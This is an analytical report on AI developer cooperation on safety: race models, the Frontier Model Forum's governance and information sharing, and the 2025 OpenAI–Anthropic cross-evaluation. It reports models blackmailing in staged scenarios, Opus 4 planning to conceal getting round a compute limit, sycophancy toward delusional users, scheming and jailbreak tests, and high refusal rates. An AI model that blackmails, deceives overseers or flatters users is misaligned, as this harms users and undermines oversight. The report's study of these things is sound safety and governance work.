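A joint tester's results can show each member how far its competitors have got. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) argue in *Racing to the Precipice* that this knowledge can be dangerous. In their model, teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and otherwise the AI causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

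With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the risk depends on what they know:

- Neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety would raise a team's chance of winning by half the size of the cut, but would raise its chance of causing a disaster by just as much. Both teams choose full safety, and the risk is zero.
- Each team knows only its own capability. A team then sets its safety at half its capability, so weak teams gamble to make up the difference. The risk of disaster is 33 per cent.
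- Both teams know both capabilities. The stronger team can be only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.4 it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent risk. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42 per cent.

The ranking of the last two cases can change when the teams are less hostile. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent when they know everyone's. The risk is still lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but a developer can hardly avoid knowing how good its own model is.

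The danger of public knowledge also depends on the strong assumption that a team with even a tiny lead is certain to win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) instead lets a team that is slightly behind win some of the time. It finds that revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners if they discover they are close. When small leads count for less, the first effect dominates, so public information is safer than private information. The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. It finds that the race becomes more dangerous the more the losers' safety matters, because each team can leave some of the safety work to the others.

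An experiment somewhat supports the idea that competitors react to each other's position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move advanced a player by one step, while an Unsafe move advanced them by one and a half and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

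Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people facing a 90 per cent maximum risk would play more safely than those facing 60 per cent, and that general attitude to risk would predict people's choices. Neither prediction came true. When they re-examined the data from the 338 participants, they found that people were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Since they found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. The participants were also risking only small payments in a game, whereas a developer's board has lawyers, shareholders and months to decide.

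A consortium should therefore separate information about hazards from information about progress. A tester could warn every member that a certain training method produces deceptive models without revealing how capable any one model is. This is hard for the most serious tests, because a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is also a test of its capability. The tester could send those scores only to the developer and, where one exists, a government supervisor, but the other members would then learn less and have less reason to pay for the tests.

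Developers may also hide more information on their own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

### What a six-week delay costs

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would last at least six weeks, or longer if safety work fell short. He called six weeks substantial because American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart," as quoted in The Business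 Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

Amodei's remark helps to explain why members of a consortium would disagree about delays. Suppose one developer will finish its next model three months before its closest competitor. The effect of a six-week hold depends on who has to stop, and what they have to stop doing:

| Rule | Leader's head start |
|---|---|
| Only the leader stops training | 1.5 months |
| Only the follower stops training | 4.5 months |
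| Both stop training for the same six weeks | 3 months |
| Nobody may release a model for six weeks after the leader finishes | 1.5 months |

The last rule applies to everyone but burdens only the leader, which has a finished model to keep off the market, while the follower goes on training and loses nothing. A leader will therefore prefer a joint pause in training, and a follower will prefer a ban on releases. A third option is to hold each model for six weeks when it reaches a dangerous level of capability. This restores the leader's three-month head start once both have waited, but the leader has to wait first and trust that the rule will still apply when the follower's turn comes.

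These interests make a vote on safety hard to interpret. If a follower votes to hold the leader's model, it may have found a real danger or it may want time to catch up. Its engineers may not be sure which reason mattered more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even actors who try to behave responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The leader therefore can't assume bad faith. Staff without ties to any member could make the decision more credible if members can't overrule them.

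How much Anthropic gave up is uncertain. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It also reports that Anthropic told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, in a prospectus that warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors." The article accepts that some delay took place, because misleading investors in a prospectus carries legal risks.

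Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. The rise doesn't show that the delay did the company little harm, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, and the price was recovering from a fall the week before. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that an earlier delay, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

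Anthropic has also accepted a shorter wait for itself than it wants the law to impose on everyone. According to Tech Trenches, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make all developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The two rules may differ for several reasons, but one would expect such a gap if competition kept Anthropic from waiting longer on its own. A consortium that could bind all its members at once would reduce how much ground each lost by waiting, although developers outside it could still move ahead. Amodei said American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

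### Rivals as critics and police

Competition also gives members a reason to help the tester. A developer that finds a serious fault in a competitor's model may win that competitor's customers. The developer's engineers know better than most outsiders where to look, which is one reason to let firms check each other's benchmark results.

Rivals will probably be better at criticizing some faults than others. Suppose that exposing a fault in member A's model would bring member B $30 million of new business but cost B $10 million because some customers would lose trust in AI in general. B would gain $20 million by speaking up. But if B's own model has the same fault, B has good reason to keep quiet, because few customers would switch from A to B and the bad publicity would hurt B too. A consortium may therefore be stricter about a fault in one member's model than about a fault that all its members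 share.

Criticism can also bring retaliation. If one developer answers every disclosure about its model with one about a rival's, both may decide they are better off saying nothing. Customers may also dismiss what developers say about each other, knowing that they compete for sales. A joint tester could reduce both problems by taking tips from members and repeating the tests under its own name. It would need to decide for itself which models to test, or the member with the largest staff could direct most of the testing at its competitors.

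A shared reputation gives members a different reason to police each other. If an accident at one developer would bring new restrictions on all of them, careful members have a stake in how a careless one behaves. Felstead expects collaboration to strengthen this interest, because each developer becomes invested in the others' commitment to safety. But a member that fears for the industry's reputation may press a competitor to fix a fault and also press the tester to keep it secret.

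The incidents at the testing company Irregular fit this mixed picture, because competition did not expose Google's case. Google's competitors may not have known about it, and they could hardly have used it to win customers because their own models had done much the same thing.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism shows how far rivals can cooperate when they don't have to judge each other. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017, after governments criticised all four for hosting terrorist material. Members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, so one platform can find copies of a file that another has identified. Most of the benefit goes to all members, because people who post such material move easily between platforms. Sharing a fingerprint also reveals little about a member's own products.

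The forum pools information, but each platform that finds a match decides under its own rules whether to remove the file. The founding companies also took seats on the forum's operating board, so the firms with the most to lose from a stricter body helped to govern it. An AI consortium on the same pattern could circulate warnings about dangerous prompts or attempts at misuse without offending any member. Testing a member's unreleased model would be much harder, because any fault it found would belong to one of the firms on the board.

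## The Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, lists the same six members. Like the forum that social media platforms set up to counter terrorist material, the Frontier Model Forum lets rivals exchange warnings without having to judge each other. It also writes guidance on the gravest risks, such as AI helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and runs the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers.

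### Six firms and their board

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology*, a page on a different trade association, gives the purpose of such bodies as "the improvement of business conditions". They are exempt from income tax, but donors can't deduct gifts to them as they could gifts to a charity. The law allows them to lobby, though Meserole testified that the Forum has a policy against it. Such a body may do work that benefits the public, but it exists to serve the shared interests of an industry.

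Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director, according to a copy of the Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024 on the website Siviq. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, one from each member firm. Four of them work in policy or public affairs, including OpenAI's head of national security policy.

The tax return lists five voting directors and classes four as "independent". These four appear to be the member firms' own appointees. On the tax form, "independent" means roughly that a director takes no money from the organisation, and the Forum paid only its executive director. The definition does not cover whether a director's employer has a stake in the board's decisions, which is what matters for safety.

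To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The Forum's *Membership* page also lists safety conditions. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish its guidelines for managing them, support outside research, and have a safety review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment." It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

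An applicant meets the condition about delays by having a process that could stop a model, even if the process never has. The applicant's own managers run that process. The page gives no rule for removing a firm that later stops meeting the conditions.

The three-year commitment contributes more to the Forum's autonomy because it limits members' discretion over money. If the three years run from the date of joining, Amazon's and Meta's commitments would end in May 2027.

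### Income, spending and staff

The Forum's income was $2 million in the year to June 2024 and $3 million the following year. These figures fit a flat fee of $500,000, paid first by the four founders and then by all six members, although neither the annual report nor the tax return gives the fee. If members do pay equally and one left, the other five could cover the lost fee by paying $100,000 more each.

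In the year to June 2024 the Forum spent $1.03 million, including about $400,000 on staff, $200,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising. It ended the year with net assets of $975,000, almost enough for another year of spending at the same rate, though it had yet to collect about half of that money. Meserole started in October 2023, and the Forum hired its second employee in March 2024.

Less is public about the following year. The annual report gives spending only as percentages, without dollar figures, and doesn't include a headcount. Programmes accounted for 55 per cent of spending in one of the two years and 61 per cent in the other, and administration for most of the rest.

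A budget of this size pays for meetings, papers and legal advice, but not for a laboratory that could test every member's models. It also means that money gives little influence over the Forum. In resource dependence theory's terms, participation gives more, because the Forum's guidance draws on what members know and its warnings consist of what they choose to send. If a leading developer left, the other five could cover its fee but would have no way to replace its knowledge.

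### The advisory board

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum also planned an advisory board of outsiders. At the launch, they promised to set it up "over the coming months" to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* repeated the promise in October 2023. On its governance page in September 2024, the Forum still wrote that a global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society "will also" inform its work. By September 2026, the equivalent page described only the board of members' representatives.

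It is unclear whether the advisory board ever existed. The future tense suggests that it had not begun work 14 months after the launch. The Forum's *Publications* page lists its announcements from July 2023 to July 2026, and none of the titles mentions an advisory board. The annual report names the six directors but no outside advisers. However, a board could have met without publicity. The Forum has also consulted outsiders in other ways, such as inviting external biosafety experts to a regular working group.

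Meridian (2023), the organisation that first ran the AI Safety Fund, announced that the fund would set up its own advisory board, in nearly the same words as the promise about the Forum's board. Evidence that the fund had advisers would therefore not show whether the Forum did.

An advisory board could not have overruled a member, but it would have given outsiders regular access to the Forum's plans. If the Forum had ignored their advice, they could have resigned and explained why. External experts at a working group can object to a draft on biosafety, but they have no comparable way to object to the Forum's priorities.

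### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share safety information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in models or their safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent.
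- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. Members can share details of suspected attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The Forum initially limited the exchange of information to members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses of the information, all related to safety or security. A firm that learns of a jailbreak in a rival's model may check its own models for the same weakness, but using the jailbreak in a sales pitch would fall outside the list. These limits reduce the private benefit a member can gain from the exchange, which gives the others less reason to withhold information.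 They are hard to enforce, though, because an engineer who has read a report about a competitor's model can't forget it when designing the next product.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used this exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate work or an attack. It planned to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

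The exchanges are confidential, and the Forum designed the arrangement to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The update includes neither the number of warnings members sent nor any case in which a warning led a firm to change a model. In May the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but outsiders can't check this. Some of the secrecy is necessary, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. A yearly count of warnings in each category would reveal much less and would show whether members use the channel regularly.

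These accounts describe the information-sharing agreement as voluntary and mention no duty to disclose or penalty for staying silent. The Forum argues that firms will share less if they fear a regulator's penalty, legal liability or a competitive loss. It distinguishes sharing, in which firms exchange lessons to prepare for future risks, from incident reporting, in which a firm notifies a government authority about a particular event, usually because a law requires it. The Forum thinks firms should generally handle near misses and early warning signs through voluntary sharing.

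The incidents at Irregular, the security company whose tests led AI models to attack real systems, show the limits of this design. All four developers involved were Forum members, and a model's attack on a real company seems to fit the agreement's third category. The developers may have warned each other through the channel, but apparently nothing obliged them to, and outsiders can't find out whether they did because the channel is confidential.

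### Warnings about copied models

One use of the Forum's information-sharing channel became public when Bloomberg reported in *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which often costs much less than building an equally capable model from scratch. The firms call it adversarial when it violates their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed its participation. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so the evidence that Google and Anthropic took part comes from unnamed sources.

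Copying is both a safety problem and a commercial one. Meserole told the House subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly. American officials estimate that copying costs Silicon Valley developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit, a person familiar with their findings told Bloomberg.

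This is about the easiest kind of cooperation to arrange among rivals, because every participant loses customers to the copiers and none has to reveal that its own model is dangerous. The episode is good evidence that members will use the channel when the same action serves both safety and profit, but poor evidence that a developer would tell its rivals about an alarming ability in a model it was about to release.

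Even this cooperation required legal advice. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information firms can share under competition and export law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

### The fund under the Meridian Institute

In October 2023 the four founding firms and several philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to a new AI Safety Fund. The donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The annual report gives the fund's size as $12 million. The founders chose the Meridian Institute, a non-profit outside the AI industry, to run it. Meridian was to get support from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people experienced in making grants.

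For the first round of grants, Meridian invited particular researchers to apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains that the grants would fund only work on versions of models that developers had already deployed. Researchers therefore did not have to ask developers for early access. Their findings could not delay the release of the model they studied, but their methods might help to test the next one.

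Twelve recipients shared $4 million from the fund. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation it funded, produced a test of whether AI models can help with practical problems in virus research. The test has 322 questions, some with photographs and microscope images, and is available to developers' safety teams, regulators and academics. A test like this can stay in use even if its funders stop supporting it, because a developer that dislikes the results can't withdraw the questions.

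Meridian opened the second round to competition. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for proposals on biosecurity, offered between $350,000 and $600,000 for projects of up to a year. It suggested topics, such as whether models can help someone obtain a dangerous virus, but applicants could propose others in the field. The fund described itself as "independent of its funders" and promised that critical views of them would not rule out a grant. Applicants also had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy. The fund made the same promises in a call on AI agents.

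These calls were for technical research, so a critic of the funders could win a grant to study whether their models help people make weapons, but a study of whether the firms keep their safety promises would have been a poor fit for the calls.

### After Meridian

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. A notice of the change, on an unofficial copy of the fund's website, presents the Forum's "close connection" to leading developers as an advantage. The connection probably does help staff identify research that developers will use, but the change also removed the outside administrator, whom a firm would previously have had to persuade to reject a proposal it disliked. The people who run the fund now work for the Forum, whose board consists of representatives of its member firms.

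Meridian was never completely separate from the firms. It described the Forum as its partner, the advisory committee was to include company experts, and four developers supplied part of the money. But Meridian had purposes besides serving AI developers, whereas the Forum depends on those developers for its income.

The second round of grants began under Meridian and finished under the Forum. Meridian published the calls in November and December 2024, with applications due in January 2025. The Forum awarded the grants in November 2025, dividing more than $5 million among eleven recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published that December, credits "a rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers, so it is unclear whether Meridian's advisers had already ranked the proposals or the Forum's staff chose the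 winners themselves.

The fund's choices don't look especially timid. It paid Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. FAR.AI, a research organisation, is studying how well models' safety measures hold up against people trying to defeat them. Either project could produce results that embarrass a Forum member. But the rejected proposals, about nine in ten, are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the fund passed over more embarrassing projects.

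By the annual report's figures, the fund has at most $2.8 million left after the two rounds, before running costs. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent obstacles to progress in AI safety and security. The Forum will decide both which obstacles are urgent and who gets these grants. Neither this page nor the December announcement repeats the earlier promise about critics of the funders. The Forum may still honour that promise, and could make its commitment more credible by handing the choice to an outside panel and naming the panel's members.

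### The Forum and the five safety decisions

The Forum has done some work on each of the five safety decisions, mostly by giving advice:

| Safety decision | The Forum's contribution |
|---|---|
| What to test | Publishes lists of test types and pays for new tests |
| What access testers get | Publishes guidance on outside assessments |
| Who sees the results | Proposes which biosafety results to publish, share with trusted experts or keep private |
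| What counts as passing | Describes when a model's biological abilities may call for more tests or safeguards |
| Whether to delay or stop a model | Admits only firms whose own review process could lead to a delay |

Members may ignore this advice, and each still makes all five decisions about its own models. The guidance is also based on what members already think. The annual report presents the biosafety threshold as an emerging industry consensus and the proposal on disclosing results as the preliminary thinking of member firms. Such a consensus can bring the least careful member closer to the rest, but it is unlikely to include a requirement that all six would find burdensome.

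The Forum seems to have almost no formal autonomy over safety decisions, and there is no public evidence that it has any in practice. Its publications page lists briefs, technical reports and comments on government proposals but, judging by the titles, no verdict on a particular member's model.

The Forum arguably can't protect the public from a member that ignores its advice. But its founders created it to identify good practice, support research and help firms share information, and it has done some of each. The power to punish members might hinder that work, because engineers would hesitate to report faults that their firm could be punished for.

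This defence justifies keeping enforcement separate from a confidential channel, but not having no enforcement. The Forum's distinction between information-sharing and incident reporting allows firms to share warnings privately while a government authority requires reports of serious events. Three of its members are now planning a separate standards body, which suggests that they also see a need the Forum was not designed to meet. It is fairer to criticise the Forum over the advisory board, because the founders promised one and it would have needed no power over any member.

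## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

On 27 August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, each published a report on how the other's models had behaved in its own safety tests. The Forum itself apparently hasn't published findings about a named developer's models. Both companies have since replaced the models tested, so the results are out of date, but the exchange is still useful evidence of what competing developers will let each other examine and what they will publish about each other.

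### How the exchange worked

Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July 2025, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). It tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which worked through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

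All six models were already on sale. The testers reached them through an API, which lets software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters that it ran outside the model. Those filters might otherwise have blocked requests and kept testers from seeing how the model itself would respond. Neither company said which filters it had relaxed.

OpenAI had more access to Claude's reasoning than Anthropic had to that of OpenAI's reasoning models. Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI could read at least some of Claude's, and published passages in which Opus 4 planned how to avoid admitting that it had got round a limit on its computing budget. A tester that sees only the final answer in such a case may be unable to tell whether the model lied or made a mistake.

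The two companies also looked for different things. Anthropic examined whether models would flatter users, act to protect themselves, report wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, or help people do harm. It tested whether the models could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. OpenAI examined whether models kept to their original instructions under pressure, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed.

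### What the companies found

Anthropic did much of its testing with an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played users in invented situations. Anthropic averaged most of the scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when simulated users asked for help with serious crimes, such as planning terrorist attacks or making bombs. A simple request was usually enough to get help. However, the auditor had given the models instructions that encouraged cooperation, and some filters were off, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT would have given the same help.

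Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, models came to encourage simulated users who seemed delusional, which was especially common with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4. In a staged scenario that gave models a chance to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models, so their rates aren't comparable with the others'.

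OpenAI found that Claude was very good at keeping to its instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret. On factual questions without web search, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. They made few false statements as a result, but in a test about real people o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as they did, and also more false ones.

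OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 scenarios, running each 100 times. One scenario tested whether a model would falsely claim to have finished an impossible programming task. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and OpenAI saw almost no overall difference between the two companies' models.

Both companies found faults in their own methods that had made the competitor look worse. On one jailbreak test, OpenAI's automatic grader put Claude slightly behind o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors, because the grader often marked a tactful refusal as a failure. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6 per cent of transcripts. Anthropic blamed its own software, which had been built for Claude. A less scrupulous tester could have left such problems out of its report, and outside readers would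 have struggled to notice.

### Who made the safety decisions

No central body ran the exchange. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research helped to arrange it, but neither company's report gives Apollo any authority over the findings. It was also a one-off pilot, so it falls short of a consortium. The two companies divided the five safety decisions between them:

| Safety decision | Who made it in 2025 |
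|---|---|
| What to test | The testing company, mostly from its existing tests |
| What access testers get | The tested company |
| Who sees the results | The testing company published them, after showing them to the other |
| What counts as passing | Nobody set a common pass mark |
| Whether to delay or stop a model | The tested company, which had already released it |

The testers had more freedom than a consortium's staff would usually have, because neither company paid the other. Anthropic could criticise GPT-4.1 without risking its own budget. But each company needed the other's permission to test with the filters relaxed.

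Bowman and colleagues explain that the companies exchanged results before publication to make major misunderstandings less likely. Each could therefore point out mistakes in the other's findings. Neither report mentions a right to veto or rewrite the other's text, or any objection that the tester overruled. So there is no evidence of actual autonomy in the strict sense, which would require the tester to have published a finding despite the tested company's attempt to stop it.

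Neither company had a duty to act on what the other found. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it launched in early August, improved on sycophancy, made-up facts and resistance to misuse. But the launch came only about a month after Anthropic finished testing, and OpenAI said the problems Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. Anthropic reported that its next model, Opus 4.1, was significantly better on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy. It had also changed the standing instructions it gives its models. Neither company traced a particular change to one of the other's findings.

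The exercise is more likely to have improved the companies' testing methods, and those improvements could remain useful after the tested models are replaced. Anthropic said that evaluating OpenAI's models had helped it improve its tools, and OpenAI valued Anthropic's scenarios on subjects that its own tests had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing.

Publishing the results also did fairly little harm to either company, because by 27 August each had a newer model that it said had improved on the reported faults. A report in early July would have appeared before either newer model was on sale, and a report before the tested models were released might have affected whether they went on sale at all.

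### Anthropic closes OpenAI's general access

In late July 2025, after the tests but before the companies published their reports, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, reports that Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while preparing GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product, train competing models or reverse engineer the service, according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*.

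OpenAI replied that it tested other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety, and that this was standard in the industry. Its communications chief, Hannah Wong, called the decision disappointing "considering our API remains available to them," in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI’s access to Claude*. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

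That exception is hard to apply because the same test can serve both safety and commercial purposes. WIRED reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and safety-related prompts, including some about self-harm. The safety prompts look much like a safety evaluation, but they could also show OpenAI how its next model compared with a competitor's, which is commercially valuable just before a launch. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the question, decided which testing counted as safety evaluation.

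Nothing suggests that the dispute changed either company's report. The tests were already complete, and Anthropic said publicly that it was open to more. But if the dispute had begun in May, OpenAI would have had to ask Anthropic to relax its safety filters while Anthropic was accusing OpenAI of breaking a contract. Anthropic's promise of continued access didn't mention filters, so it could have kept the promise and still made serious tests of dangerous behaviour much harder by refusing to relax them.

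The tested company's control over access is also a problem when the tester isn't a competitor. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model. The institute sells no competing product, so rivalry can't explain the decision. But because the arrangement was voluntary, the institute had no more right to access the model than OpenAI would have had.

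Unlike the institute, a competitor can defend itself by closing its own API in return. OpenAI apparently chose not to do so at the time, since Wong said that Anthropic still had access. The threat protects a testing arrangement only while both sides value it. If both cut access, neither can test the other, and the public loses both sets of findings.

### Are rivals good testers?

The best argument for using competitors as testers is that they know what to look for. They build similar systems, employ people who look for dangerous behaviour full-time, and already have tests that most outsiders would need months to develop. Bowman and colleagues add that there are too many ways to design a test scenario for any single team to explore them all.

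Some of each developer's skill at testing is specific to its own models. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around problems it knew Claude had. Such tests are good at finding faults that a competitor's models share with the tester's, but they may miss faults that only the competitor's models have. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its test of conflicting instructions, in which Claude did very well.

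Competitors may have less commercial motive to expose each other's faults if they expect to test each other again. Suppose exposing a fault in A's model wins B $20 million of business but costs A $30 million, because not every customer who leaves A goes to B. If both expose each other's faults, each gains $20 million and loses $30 million, leaving each $10 million worse off than if both had kept quiet.

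Now suppose B exposes A in the first round while A says nothing, and both then expose each other in every later round. With one later round, B is still $10 million ahead. With three, it is $10 million behind and would have done better if both had stayed silent throughout. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a regular testing programme, though it would cover more models than a single pilot, would also give the companies more reason to go easy on each other.

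The 2025 reports don't show whether this happened. Anthropic published serious criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its praise for o3 reflected somewhat poorly on its own products. OpenAI criticised Claude's refusals and described how Opus 4 had deceived people in test scenarios. But both reports are friendly in tone, and each company chose which of its tests to run. A reader can't tell whether either company left out a test because it expected an embarrassing result.

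Independent repeat tests, like those in the Gujarat audits, would help here. Anthropic has released some of its test materials, including the blackmail scenarios, so others can repeat part of its work on models they can access. It expects closely coordinated exchanges to be a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and expertise in unfamiliar models. OpenAI found its own tests straightforward to run, but thought common software and standards would make future exchanges easier.

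Trade secrets are a further obstacle. A competitor testing a model through a public API learns little that it couldn't learn as a customer. Reading the model's private reasoning or testing it before release would help the competitor understand it much better, but might also reveal how the developer trained it and how soon a strong new product would reach the market. Developers therefore have the most reason to refuse the access that would make the tests most useful.

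### Proposals for mutual testing in 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a more formal arrangement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding agreement that would give each company API access to the other's commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Neither would keep the other's data. The deal would exclude unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*.

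The deal seems to have been a serious proposal, but it is unclear whether the companies ever signed it. The Information relied on a person with direct knowledge of the talks, and AzerNEWS, relaying its report, says it was uncertain whether the companies had finished the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. Ehsan (2026) claims in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that they quietly dropped the deal after it reached the contracts stage. Other accounts of the same report don't mention this. On 27 October, Fladgate still described the companies as negotiating, though this was in a review of September's news.

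A contract could improve on the pilot by making access harder to withdraw during a dispute. It would have to define safety evaluation clearly enough that the tested company couldn't reclassify an unwelcome test as product research, and it would also have to cover the filters. As reported, though, the deal applies only to models already on sale, so it would leave out any test that could delay a new one.

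The promise not to keep data would reassure a company that fears a competitor will train on its model's answers. But both companies published conversations with each other's models in 2025, and a tester that had to delete such records would find it hard to defend a disputed finding or check later whether a fix had worked. The contract could let an outside party hold the records instead.

Elon Musk told a Los Angeles conference on 14 September that he suggested xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies let competitors run safety tests on their models, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* adds that the tests would happen before release. Musk conceded that the system might not be perfect but thought it would make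 finding problems far more likely. He said that xAI's competitors had not accepted the idea.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, as Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. Neither the pledge nor this work gives a competitor the right to test an unreleased model.

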